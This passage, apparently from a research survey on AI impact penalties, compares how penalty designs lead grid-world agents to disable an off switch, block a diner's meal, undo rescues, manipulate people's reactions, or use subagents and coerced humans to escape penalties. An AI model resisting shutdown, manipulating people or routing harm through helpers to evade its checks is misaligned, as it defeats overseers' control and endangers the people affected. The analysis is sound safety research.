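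Turner had worked through a numerical example in 2018. A robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if it can stand on a particular square, and it assigns a 95% probability to a human switching it off. Doing nothing leaves each goal worth 0.05 on average, while disabling the switch raises each to 1, an average change of 0.95. Turner divided this by the impact of a mild reference action, set at 0.5, to get a penalty of 1.9. The task can never be worth more than 1, so the penalty for disabling the switch always exceeds the task's value. If the robot switches itself off, each goal falls from 0.05 to 0 and the penalty is 0.1.

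If the chance of shutdown is only 0.1%, the penalty for disabling the switch falls to 0.002. But disabling it then improves the robot's prospects by at most 0.001, so the robot still has no reason to do it. When the robot sees the human reaching for the switch, it predicts a higher chance of shutdown, and the penalty rises again.

### What the agents did

Turner and colleagues tested this in Correction, another of their five grid worlds. The episode ends after two time steps unless the agent disables an off switch by touching it, and a yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown. The agent can't reach its goal in time without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to fail its task.

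Krakovna and colleagues ran their own tests in the same environment, under its earlier name, Survival Incentive. The table combines the results of the two studies and leaves out agents that didn't use rollouts.

| Baseline and penalty | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, absolute | leaves the switch alone | not tested |
| Stepwise inaction, loss-only | disables it | not tested |
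| Initial inaction, absolute | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |
| Initial inaction, loss-only | disables it | disables it |
| Starting state, absolute | disables it | leaves it alone |
| Starting state, loss-only | not tested | leaves it alone |

With either inaction baseline, the absolute penalty protected the switch and the loss-only penalty didn't. Krakovna and colleagues found this for both relative reachability and attainable utility, but they had no stepwise results because their way of calculating rollouts relied on an assumption that fails in this environment. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a blog post summarising the work, says the two separately programmed studies agreed except on the starting-state baseline, and calls the agreement encouraging.

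An absolute penalty is not enough by itself. A version of AUP that learned without a model, and so couldn't calculate rollouts, also disabled the switch. It compared acting now with waiting one step and then pursuing each auxiliary goal as well as possible. The best way to pursue almost any goal after waiting is to disable the switch, so it was comparing disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later.

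Turner and colleagues illustrate the size of the error with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, staying on forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their default of $\gamma = 0.996$. The penalty for disabling the switch should be 250, but the one-step comparison makes it 1. Having the agent keep waiting in both branches before comparing them fixes this, because the agent is then off in one branch and on in the other.

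The evidence for counting gains is still narrow. Loss-only AUP did worse than the absolute version in only one of the five worlds, Correction, which has only about nineteen states. The only rescue in the five worlds is of a vase, and the agent earns its task reward for saving it, so the tests can't be used to estimate how many unrewarded rescues an absolute penalty would prevent. Krakovna and colleagues warn that their result doesn't carry over to another test environment, in which interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. This limitation is significant because an operator might well want to pause a machine without ending its run.

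### A supervisor's signal or an obstacle

When Turner first presented AUP in 2018, Krakovna doubted that penalising gains was a good idea. The penalty might stop an agent from avoiding shutdown, but it might also cripple the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. She pointed out that the button in the shutdown test could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should leave alone, or an obstacle that happens to stop the agent, which it should disable. Nothing in the grid world distinguishes the two, and an agent that avoids all large gains will behave wrongly in the second case.

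Turner replied that designers could raise the agent's impact budget until the agent overcame ordinary obstacles. The early version of AUP divided the penalty by this budget, so a larger budget meant a smaller penalty. Krakovna asked whether that would also weaken the protection for the off switch, and it would, at least in Turner's example. Tripling the budget cuts the penalty for disabling the switch from 1.9 to about 0.63. If the robot's task is to stand on one of the three squares, it gains 0.95 by disabling the switch, which is now more than the penalty, so it would disable it.

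Turner's fuller answer was that a button inside a simulated game differs from the switch on the real machine. Designers could calibrate the budget on small movements inside the game, then raise it enough for the agent to get past the simulated button. Escaping real shutdown would still carry an enormous penalty. This is a good answer when the obstacle affects the agent's attainable utilities much less than the switch does. But if a falling shelf would disable a factory robot for as long as its supervisor would by switching it off, dodging the shelf raises the robot's attainable utilities as much as dodging the supervisor, and no budget permits one without the other.

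Their disagreement was partly about what impact measures are for. Krakovna thought people would ultimately want advanced AI to have a large beneficial impact, so a measure should prevent damage without discouraging improvements. She also thought a measure should not treat causing an event the same as preventing it, especially if the event is irreversible. Turner had a more limited use in mind, a system that answers technical questions and helps people solve alignment problems. He was happy for such a system not to improve itself much. Without a penalty on gaining power, he argued, the rest of the measure would have to be almost exactly right, because a very capable agent would exploit any mistake in it.

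Turner later wrote that penalising gains seemed to work when he introduced the idea, but that he had no clear principled reason for it. He now justified it on the grounds that an agent that gains power often makes life harder for everyone else. This argument also applies beyond the off switch, for instance to an agent that kills a guard to get into a storeroom. A penalty on losses alone might miss that case completely.

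Krakovna suggested looking for a specialised way to keep agents interruptible before accepting such a serious drawback. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) explores one, in which agents have no preference between a short run and a long one but can still prefer one short run to another. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. Rescuing somebody needn't change how long the agent runs, so this approach doesn't have the same built-in bias against rescues. If it worked reliably, the off switch would no longer be a reason to penalise every gain, but the storeroom would still be one.

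### Comparing with the current state

Turner objected that Shimi's current-state proposal would encourage agents to avoid shutdown. This puzzled Shimi, who expected the lowest-impact choice to be letting the shutdown happen, since avoiding it would go against somebody else's will.

Turner explained that the agent is currently on and can avoid shutdown. If it lets somebody switch it off, its attainable utilities fall far below their current level, so the penalty is very large. If it disables the switch, those utilities stay roughly the same. The formula has no term for what anybody wants, so acting against somebody's wishes adds nothing to the penalty.

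Changing the baseline changes what is penalised, but it doesn't distinguish an agent rescuing someone from an agent avoiding being switched off. AUP penalises both actions, while a loss-only penalty with the stepwise baseline penalises neither. A penalty based on comparison with the current state penalises an agent for letting someone die, but also for letting itself be switched off.

The experiments don't settle how strong the resulting incentive would be. Because shutdown comes two steps into the episode, the starting state is a close substitute for the current state in this test, but the studies got different results using it. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled the switch, as his reply would predict. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone, and the researchers thought this was probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. If so, the penalty for permanently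 losing the switch protected it, and a switch that the agent could later repair might not be protected in this way.

### Exempting gains to other people

A designer could try to exempt rescues by treating the agent's survival separately. The goal that pays 1 for every step the agent stays on would get an absolute penalty, and every other goal would get a loss-only penalty:

$$d(s; s') = w_{\text{on}}\,\big|V_{\text{on}}(s') - V_{\text{on}}(s)\big| + \sum_{g} w_g \max\big(V_g(s') - V_g(s),\, 0\big).$$

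With rollouts, the agent would be penalised for escaping shutdown, because that would raise $V_{\text{on}}$, but not for saving the woman with the door codes, provided that saving her didn't affect how long it stayed on. The agent wouldn't need to represent people. But killing the storeroom guard could again go unpenalised, because the agent would gain supplies without staying on any longer.

The penalty would also still apply to some rescues. Suppose the supervisor collapses on her way to the switch. If the robot does nothing, she dies and it stays on, but if it revives her, she switches it off. Reviving her therefore lowers $V_{\text{on}}$, so the robot is penalised for saving her life. An ordinary loss-only penalty has the same problem, because being switched off also lowers the robot's attainable utility for its other goals.

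To cover the storeroom killing as well, the penalty would have to count all the agent's gains except those that come from other people being better off. Attainable utilities alone don't show where a gain came from. When the woman survives, they rise because the agent can open more doors, just as they would if it had stolen her keys. The designer could distinguish the two cases by editing the baseline before counting gains. If she is alive in the actual outcome, the designer makes her alive in the baseline too, and counts only the gains that remain. The rescue then produces no gain, because the agent has access to the door codes in both states, but stealing her keys or hiding from the supervisor still produces one.

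This edit requires a model in which people are separate from the rest of the world, so that the calculation can change one person's condition and predict what else would change. Measures based on other people's abilities, discussed later, need something similar. The model must also specify which facts about a person to edit. Suppose the robot persuades the supervisor not to press the switch. If the edit copies everything about her into the baseline, including her new decision, she leaves the robot on in both states, and persuading her doesn't count as a gain.

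The edit should therefore copy her survival and leave out her change of mind. Both are facts about her that help the robot, so we can't tell from the robot's abilities which to copy. Somebody has to specify that being alive is good for her and that the decision to switch the robot off should remain hers. Krakovna doubted that impact measures could do without this kind of knowledge. On AXRP, she and Filan discussed why nobody minds if a robot slightly alters next year's weather, but everyone would mind if it deliberately steered a hurricane into a city.

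## The sushi belt: counting changes the agent did not cause

The starting-state baseline penalises every change since the agent was switched on, no matter who or what caused it, so the agent has a reason to save somebody's life. But most changes people make are not deaths, and the agent has a reason to stop those too.

### A dish on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world called Sushi to show this. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner, moving one square each time the agent acts, and the diner eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and moving does not reduce its reward. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or steps into the dish's square and pushes it off the belt. Pushing the dish off is an example of interference, in which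 an agent tries to lower its own penalty by stopping a change it did not cause.

One of the penalties in the experiment was relative reachability, which starts from how easily the agent could get from one state to another:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, distance doesn't matter and only the chance of ever arriving counts. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the possible states $z$ in the set $S$:

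$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z \in S} \max\big(R(s';z) - R(s;z),\, 0\big).$$

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four states because each vase is either intact or broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$, an agent that starts with both vases intact can reach all four states. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only the two states in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is 2/4.

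Suppose a visitor breaks the first vase while the agent stands still. With the starting-state baseline, the penalty is again 2/4, because the formula depends only on the two states, not on how the room got from one to the other. The agent could reduce the penalty to 0 by holding the visitor back. With an inaction baseline, the visitor breaks the vase in the comparison state too, so the agent's penalty is 0 if it leaves him alone. The diner's meal is like the visitor's accident, because once he has eaten the sushi, every state with an uneaten dish is out of reach.

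### What the agents did with the sushi

The agents learned through tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how well each action would turn out in each state. They explored less and less over 9,000 training episodes, then ran for another 1,000 without exploring. The researchers tested each of the three baselines with each of three deviation measures and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled performance so that 1 meant reaching the goal and leaving the dish alone, and 0 meant taking the dish off the belt.

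| Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability of the baseline state | leaves the dish | leaves the dish | leaves the dish |
| Relative reachability | takes the dish | leaves the dish | leaves the dish |
| Attainable utility | takes the dish | leaves the dish | leaves the dish |

The two agents that took the dish scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to go after the sushi and usually didn't. Adding a safety penalty therefore made the behaviour worse. Whether the penalty counted gains as well as losses made little difference here, though it mattered a lot for the off switch.

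Unreachability, the older measure from work on safe exploration, passes with the starting-state baseline only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum of 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

Krakovna and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best result for each agent, so none of those weights kept the two failing agents away from the dish. As in Damage, both routes to the goal earn the same reward, so the result doesn't show how much reward an agent would give up to stop someone from eating the sushi.

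### Stopping a meal and preventing a death

Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour in Interference, one of the five worlds they used to test AUP. A pallet moves across the grid towards a human, and the agent can stop it by touching it. They had a factory in mind, where a robot should not impede the workers. Of their seven agents, only the AUP variant with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. They pointed out that this baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands.

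They also proposed a way to think about the three baselines, as assumptions about how the world comes to suit the designers' purposes:

- With the starting-state baseline, the world is already arranged as it should be.
- With the initial inaction baseline, the processes under way at the start will arrange it.
- With the stepwise baseline, those processes keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does.

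A fatal accident violates the second and third assumptions, and a delivery violates the first. But the pallet is a delivery only because of how the grid is described. The same squares and moves could represent a runaway trolley about to crush the worker. The starting-state agent would stop the trolley, and the other six would let it through, as they did with the pallet.

The formula counts a meal and a death the same way, as something that existed at the start and no longer exists. If the agent played no part in either, the starting-state baseline still penalises it for both, while the inaction baselines penalise it for neither. An agent needs more information about which losses matter if it is to save the worker and let the diner eat.

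Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state in the sum its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value the ability to reach some states much more than others. With heavy weights on states where people are alive and almost none on states with uneaten sushi, even a starting-state agent might behave well in both cases. But the weights would then be what distinguishes harms from harmless changes such as someone eating a meal, and impact measures were appealing because designers might not have to supply that distinction.

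### When people react to the agent

The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so an inaction baseline can include his meal. It's harder to handle things that people do *because of* the agent. Turner worked on this problem in 2018, shortly before he developed AUP. He called an agent clingy if it stops both itself and other people from having certain effects.

Turner's example was a small forest fire in California. An agent might light the fire, persuade somebody to light it, or predictably but unintentionally provoke somebody into lighting it. It might also set off a long chain of events that ends with somebody lighting it, or do something trivial that leads to a fire by pure chance. Turner was not sure that the agent's responsibility literally differs between these cases, because in each one the fire happens if the agent acts and not otherwise. He suspected that they feel different mainly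 because we are uncertain about the results of our actions.

Counting everything that follows from an action causes problems in human ethics too. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that if there is a moral constraint against doing harm, beyond the general aim of good outcomes, then plausible assumptions about the long-run effects of everyday actions imply that we should try to do as little as possible. The response they find most promising is to accept a highly demanding duty to do good over the long term. This response doesn't work for an impact penalty, which contains no duty to do good.

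Turner tried instead to separate the agent's effects from other people's. Write $E(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ for everything that happens, now or later, if a human follows policy $\pi_H$ and a machine follows policy $\pi_M$. The simplest approach penalises the machine for

$$E(\pi_H, \pi_M) \setminus E(\pi_H, \varnothing),$$

which is the set of effects that occur when the machine acts and would not occur if it did nothing. If the machine's behaviour annoys a man so much that he smashes a window, the window counts against the machine. It therefore has a reason to manage people's reactions. One commenter on Turner's proposal imagined an AI that expects its work to provoke drastic action and manipulates people so that they stay calm. Turner agreed that an agent with this simple penalty might do that.

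His next version lets the man react in both branches of the comparison. It predicts what he would do after seeing the machine carry out its plan, and then supposes that he does this while the machine does nothing:

$$E(\pi_H, \pi_M) \setminus E(\pi_{H \mid \pi_M}, \varnothing).$$

The man now smashes the window in both branches, so the measure doesn't penalize the machine for it. The comparison still fails if the machine makes the man's act possible. If the machine pushes a vase within his reach and he decides to break it, the measure penalizes the machine for his decision, because no vase is within his reach in the comparison branch. Turner therefore switched to making a new comparison at each step, which he believed would exclude the human's effects in general.

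Turner also saw that the success came with a loophole. Suppose the machine threatens to burn down a man's house unless he kills his neighbour, and the man gives in. In the second formula, he acts on the threat in both branches, so the machine's penalty leaves out the neighbour's death. Turner concluded that a machine could escape the penalty by getting people to cause harm on its behalf, and that his final version had the same loophole.

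If an impact measure counts other people's reactions, the agent has a reason to control people so that they don't add to its penalty. Excluding those reactions creates the reverse of the sushi problem, in which the agent has a reason to use people because nothing they do for it adds to its penalty. Turner asked how anyone could distinguish, without relying on values, between a machine that makes somebody break a vase at gunpoint and one that does something after which somebody decides to break a vase.

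In Foot's example, a mob kills five hostages if a judge refuses to frame an innocent man. Most people don't think that the judge who refuses has killed them. An impact measure that leaves out other people's acts gives him a penalty of 0, which seems right, but it would also give 0 to a judge who had stirred up the mob in the first place.

### The replies to Turner

One commenter doubted that counting people's reactions would lead an agent to freeze everybody, since freezing people is a very large effect. The commenter suggested that the penalty might just make the agent avoid undue influence. Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to undo its own work.

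He considered penalising any departure from the history in which the machine does nothing, but this would more or less force the world to follow that one history. That history might also be a strange baseline, because if a new AI did nothing, its makers would probably decide the design had failed and try another, so the baseline world would contain a different AI.

The commenter thought the real tradeoff might instead be that a comparison from the start discourages manipulation but can lead an agent to undo its own good work, while a stepwise comparison avoids the undoing but doesn't discourage manipulation. The commenter wondered whether combining the two could avoid both problems.

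Inaction rollouts help somewhat if the agent's model of the world includes people. The rollout after a threat then contains the killing and the rollout after a no-op does not, so the agent is penalized for the killing when it makes the threat. How much this helps depends on how accurately and how far ahead the model predicts. The planning agents in the AUP experiments looked no further than the ninth time step, and a person may need longer than that to give in. The same commenter warned that such gaps would give an agent an incentive to channel its impact through effects that are difficult to model.

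### Building another agent

An agent that can build a helper might not need to corrupt a human. Stuart Armstrong called such helpers subagents in a series of blog posts in 2020, which he then combined into *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. He argues that an agent can create another agent whose actions do not add to the first agent's penalty.

The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable to helpers. Once the helper is running, it continues whether or not its maker takes another action, so its actions appear in both the actual outcome and the baseline. Armstrong claims in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that a helper completely undermines every impact measure that uses this baseline.

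With the initial inaction baseline, the effect of building a helper depends on what the penalty measures. The helper wouldn't exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, so the helper's effects on the world still count. Armstrong finds that building one makes no difference for measures of the world in general. For measures of the agent's own abilities, such as attainable utility, he finds that a helper lets the agent become more powerful than the penalty should allow but doesn't let it become weaker.

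On this account, a killing that lowers the agent's own abilities would still incur a penalty under the initial inaction baseline, even if a helper carried it out. But the penalty on gains, which was meant to protect the off switch and the guard outside the storeroom, would fail.

One reader thought the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents, and gave an example to show the difficulty. Alice and Bob's son, Carl, walks around and breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and people use a complicated set of rules to decide such questions. The reader expected that a robust measure would need to include some of that detail.

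Turner replied that responsibility is "a red herring in impact measurement". That is reasonable if the aim is to stop an agent from gaining power, which was his main hope for these measures. It is less convincing for the cases here, where the same person dies and the only difference is who or what caused the death.

### Rewarding what would have been possible anyway

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, approached interference from another direction. They reasoned that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. So they gave the agent an additional reward for remaining able to do an unknown future task:

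$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\,\big[F(1)\,V_1(s) + F(2)\,V_2(s) + \cdots\big].$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task will be task $i$, which is to reach a particular state. The researchers made every task equally likely. $V_i(s)$ is the value of starting task $i$ from the present state $s$, which is higher the sooner the agent can finish. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends at this step and $1-\gamma$ if it continues.

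This basic version makes the agent interfere. A small example in the paper has two states, which we can call "sushi uneaten" and "sushi eaten". If the agent does nothing, the first irreversibly becomes the second. By stopping the diner from eating, the agent stays able to do either a future task that needs the sushi uneaten or one that needs it eaten, instead of only the latter. Under the paper's formula, the agent does better by keeping the sushi uneaten whenever $F(\text{uneaten}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten})$, where $F$ is the probability of the task that needs that state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent leaves the diner alone only if the task that needs eaten sushi is at least a hundred times as likely as the one that needs it uneaten.

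The example also suggests an exact definition of interference. Suppose the task reward is removed, so that $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the agent's only reward. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy then earns more $r_{\text{aux}}$ than a chosen baseline policy that represents the default course of action, such as doing nothing.

To remove that incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the beginning and is now in state $s'$. Both agents attempt the future task, and the real one gets its reward only when both have finished. In a world without chance, this replaces $V_i(s)$ with

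$$V_i(s, s') = \min\big(V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\big).$$

The agent gets no credit for being able to do something that wouldn't have been possible by default. Since the smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them, no policy can earn more $r_{\text{aux}}$ than the baseline policy. In a world without chance, this removes the incentive to interfere. The researchers note that the agent then has the same incentives as under a relative reachability penalty with the initial inaction baseline.

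They tested this in a new version of Sushi, where going after the dish makes the route to the goal longer, and in several worlds with boxes that can get stuck. The exact method has to store values for every pair of states, so they also tried a neural network that estimates those values. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode.

| Added reward | Sushi taken | Box pushed into a corner | Side effects in a two-box puzzle |
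|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The agent without a baseline took the longer route to get the sushi, so this result is stronger than the earlier one, in which taking the dish required no detour. Adding the baseline made no difference in the box worlds, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it. In a three-box puzzle, the exact method ran out of memory, and the network averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no added reward.

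### Somebody who would have died anyway

None of these worlds contains a death, but we can apply the formula to the woman from the ten-goal example by treating the ten goals as ten equally likely future tasks, each worth 1 if the agent can still do it and 0 if it can't. Six of the tasks require her to be alive. The last two columns give the sum over the tasks, before multiplying by $\beta D$.

| | Tasks possible now | Tasks possible by default | Reward without baseline | Reward with baseline |
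|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving her alone when she is safe | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Killing her when she is safe | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Letting her die | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rescuing her | 10 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Without the baseline, the agent gains 0.6 by rescuing her, for the same reason that it gains by taking the sushi. With the baseline, it gains nothing, but it also loses nothing, which is an improvement on AUP. Even a small task reward for saving her would make the rescue worthwhile, but without one the agent is indifferent between saving her and watching. The researchers accept such outcomes because the agent doesn't cause them, which is also the reason Krakovna gave in reply to Shimi.

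The agent loses little by killing a woman who is about to die anyway, unless it finishes its own task before she would have died. Suppose she would die in ten steps by default and the agent kills her now. It loses the reward for the six tasks only during those ten steps, because after that the reference agent can't do them either. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is about $0.06\beta$, compared with $0.6\beta$ for killing somebody who would have lived on. But if the agent finishes its own task within the ten steps, it loses the full $0.6\beta$, because the final state carries all the remaining weight.

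The method behaves differently again when the death is uncertain, because the full formula treats chance events in the real agent's run and the reference agent's run as independent. Suppose one future task needs a certain man alive, and he has a 10% chance of dying if the agent does nothing. Without intervention, he survives both runs with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent protects him completely, only the reference run carries any risk and the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent has a reason to step in.

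In general, if he would survive with probability $p$, protecting him is worth $p(1-p)$. This is greatest when his chances are even and falls to zero as $p$ does, so the agent has a reason to help people whose fate is uncertain but none to help people who are certain to die. The same calculation gives it a reason to keep the sushi from a diner who might or might not eat it.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this problem with a human who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to leave the human alone in those cases and not to break the vase in the other 90%. They suggest using the same random numbers in both runs, so that the vase breaks in the reference run exactly when it was going to break in the real one. Applied to the man, this removes the 0.09 the agent would gain by protecting him. A simulation can replay its random numbers, but the researchers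 say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

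## The vase and the cured patient: undoing a rescue

An inaction baseline gives an agent no reason to prevent a death it didn't cause, but the agent's task might. Suppose the agent is rewarded for saving someone who would otherwise have died. After the rescue, the world differs from the initial inaction baseline because that person is alive, and the agent can remove the difference by killing them. Researchers call it offsetting when an agent undoes the effect of its own earlier action to lower the penalty.

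### A rescue that keeps costing

Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world called Vase to test for offsetting. A conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and no penalty for moving. Each episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and then leave it alone.

To see why it might not, suppose the agent takes the vase off at step 1, and the vase would otherwise have broken at step 4. Suppose also that the penalty is 2 for every step on which the vase's state differs from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The reward and the number of steps match the experiment, but the other figures are hypothetical.

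| Step | If the agent keeps the vase safe | Running total | If the agent puts it back | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes it off the belt: 50 − 2 | 48 | takes it off the belt: 50 − 2 | 48 |
| 2 and 3 | −2 each | 44 | walks round the vase: −2 each | 44 |
| 4 | −2 | 42 | pushes it back onto the belt: −2 | 42 |
| 5 | −2 | 40 | the vase moves along the belt: −2 | 40 |
| 6 | −2 | 38 | the vase breaks: 0 | 40 |
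| 7 to 20 | −2 each | 10 | 0 | 40 |

An agent that never touches the vase ends with 0, so the rescue is worthwhile, but undoing the rescue adds another 30. The agent earns the reward once, for moving the vase, and keeps it when the vase breaks, while the penalty recurs for as long as the vase is whole.

If the penalty were 3 per step, keeping the vase safe would leave the agent with −10, which is worse than doing nothing. Taking it off and putting it back would still leave 35, so the agent would rescue the vase only because it could destroy it afterwards.

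### Which agents put the vase back

Without any penalty, the agent in the experiment scored 0.98, where 1 means the vase stays safe and 0 means the agent puts it back. Every penalty that used the starting-state or stepwise baseline also performed well. With the initial inaction baseline, the result depended on how the researchers measured deviation:

| Measure, with the initial inaction baseline | Loss-only penalty | Absolute penalty |
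|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, discounted | puts it back | puts it back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | leaves it safe | puts it back |
| Attainable utility, discounted | mixed | puts it back |

Undiscounted reachability ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state. After taking the vase off the belt, the agent can still reach the states in which the vase is broken, because it can put the vase back. The undiscounted loss-only penalty is therefore zero, so the agent has no penalty to offset by undoing the rescue. The absolute version also penalizes gains in reachability, and the rescue makes reachable many states with an intact vase that would otherwise have been lost.

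With discounting, even the loss-only penalty is above zero, because the states with a broken vase now take longer to reach. If one of them takes five more steps to reach, its reachability falls from 1 to about 0.95 at a discount factor of 0.99. That loss is small, but it recurs at every step, and the agent gives up nothing by breaking the vase.

This reasoning is unsettling when we replace the vase with a person. The undiscounted measure doesn't penalise the rescue because the agent could still cause the person's death. The discounted measure does penalise it, because causing that death would now take longer.

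The result for attainable utility was mixed because the agent avoided offsetting only some of the time. The researchers thought this was probably because its learning hadn't converged. They concluded that penalising reversible changes as well as irreversible ones requires the stepwise baseline.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in Offset, their version of the test, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase. Two of their seven agents put the vase back, which they compared to a factory robot building a car and immediately taking it apart. These two were an AUP variant and a relative reachability agent that imitated discounted reachability, and both used the initial inaction baseline. The other five left the vase alone. Loss-only AUP was one of the five, but it used the stepwise baseline, so its success doesn't show that ignoring gains would have been enough.

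### The cured patient

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford University, gave a human version of the problem. He considered an AI with the penalty

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i^{a} - x_i^{\varnothing} \rVert,$$

where the $x_i$ are variables describing the world, $a$ is what the AI does and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. One way to keep this sum small while curing cancer, according to his slide, is to "make sure the patient still dies". In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he adds that the death statistics for the planet would need to stay the same. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

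The two remarks differ in whom the AI has a reason to kill. If the variables track each patient, it has a reason to kill the people it cured. If they track only the number of deaths per year, it could kill anyone, including people it never treated. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a website Yudkowsky helped create, describes the second case, in which the AI kills enough people to bring the death rate back to its old level.

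A penalty based on attainable utility needn't lead the agent to kill the person it rescued. In the ten-goal example, saving the woman with the door codes raises the agent's total from 4 to 10. Under the initial inaction baseline, an absolute penalty is then 6 at every step while she lives and the doors work. The agent could lower it to 0 by killing her, but jamming the locks might work just as well. It has a reason to cancel whatever her survival made possible, by whichever method is easiest.

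A loss-only penalty with the same baseline is 0 whether the patient lives or the agent kills her, because she would have been dead by default. The penalty gives the agent no reason to undo the rescue, but it also wouldn't discourage the agent from killing her later for even a little task reward. This problem can't appear in the Vase world, because breaking the vase never earns the agent anything.

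Naiff and Goel point out that the incentive to reverse an earlier action does not depend on the harm the reversal would do. They think reversing an old change can be worse than reversing a recent one, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it; someone cured ten years ago, for example, may have children by now.

### Is it killing or letting die?

On McMahan's account, undoing either rescue is in the same category as killing, not letting die. The cure is already working and needs nothing more from the AI, just as the vase on the floor needs nothing more from the robot. It is therefore no defence that the AI only withdrew its own help and left the patient no worse off than if the AI had never existed. McMahan accepts a similar defence for the firefighter who moves his own net before the jumper lands, but that rescue is still unfinished.

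The table compares McMahan's classification of four cases with their scores, assuming that six of the ten goals depend on the person who dies. The first two cases are McMahan's own. The scores cover only the person who dies, not anyone else the net might save.

| Case | McMahan's account | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter moves the net he put there | letting die | 0 | 6 |
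| An enemy of the jumper takes the net away | killing | 6 | 6 |
| A rescuer kills a patient he has already cured | killing | 0 | 6 |
| A carer stops giving daily doses | letting die | 0 | 0 |

Each baseline gets one case wrong by McMahan's standard. The initial inaction baseline distinguishes the firefighter from the enemy, because there would have been no net without the firefighter. But it also fails to penalize the rescuer, because there would have been no cure without him. In the stepwise baseline, the net is already in place and the patient is already healthy, so it penalizes the rescuer but can't distinguish the firefighter from the enemy.

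The carer's score also depends on how the treatment works. If a machine gives the doses until someone switches it off, doing nothing keeps the patient alive, so switching it off scores 6 under the stepwise baseline. If the carer has to give each dose, stopping scores 0. Foot, however, doubted that such differences in design matter morally.

None of this explains why an agent should *prefer* the patient dead. Even Rachels's Equivalence Thesis gives no reason to kill somebody who is now well. With the initial inaction baseline, the absolute penalty counts the patient's continued life against the agent, which goes further than excusing the death as something the agent merely allowed.

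### The stepwise repair

The stepwise baseline removes the recurring penalty because it counts each change once, when the agent makes it. In the running example, suppose the agent receives a single penalty of 2 for rescuing the vase and another 2 for putting it back. The agent ends with 48 if it keeps the vase safe and 46 if it puts the vase back. After the rescue, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving it alone.

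This works for the vase because the agent has to rescue it before it can undo the rescue, but an agent can harm a patient before curing her. Suppose the woman in the ten-goal example has a cancer that will kill her in a month, and the agent earns its reward when the tumour is gone. If the agent just cures her, AUP's penalty before scaling is 6. But it could first give her a slow poison that will kill her on the day the cancer would have. She was going to die that day anyway, so if the rollout reaches her death, the penalty for the poison is 0. When the agent then removes the tumour, the penalty is also 0, because the poison will kill her with or without the cancer.

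The agent earns the full reward, and the patient still dies, as in Yudkowsky's example. The same weakness excused Howard-Snyder's SS officer, but here the agent also gains from it. A loss-only penalty would also be 0 for a cure without poison, so the agent would have no reason either to add the poison or to leave it out.

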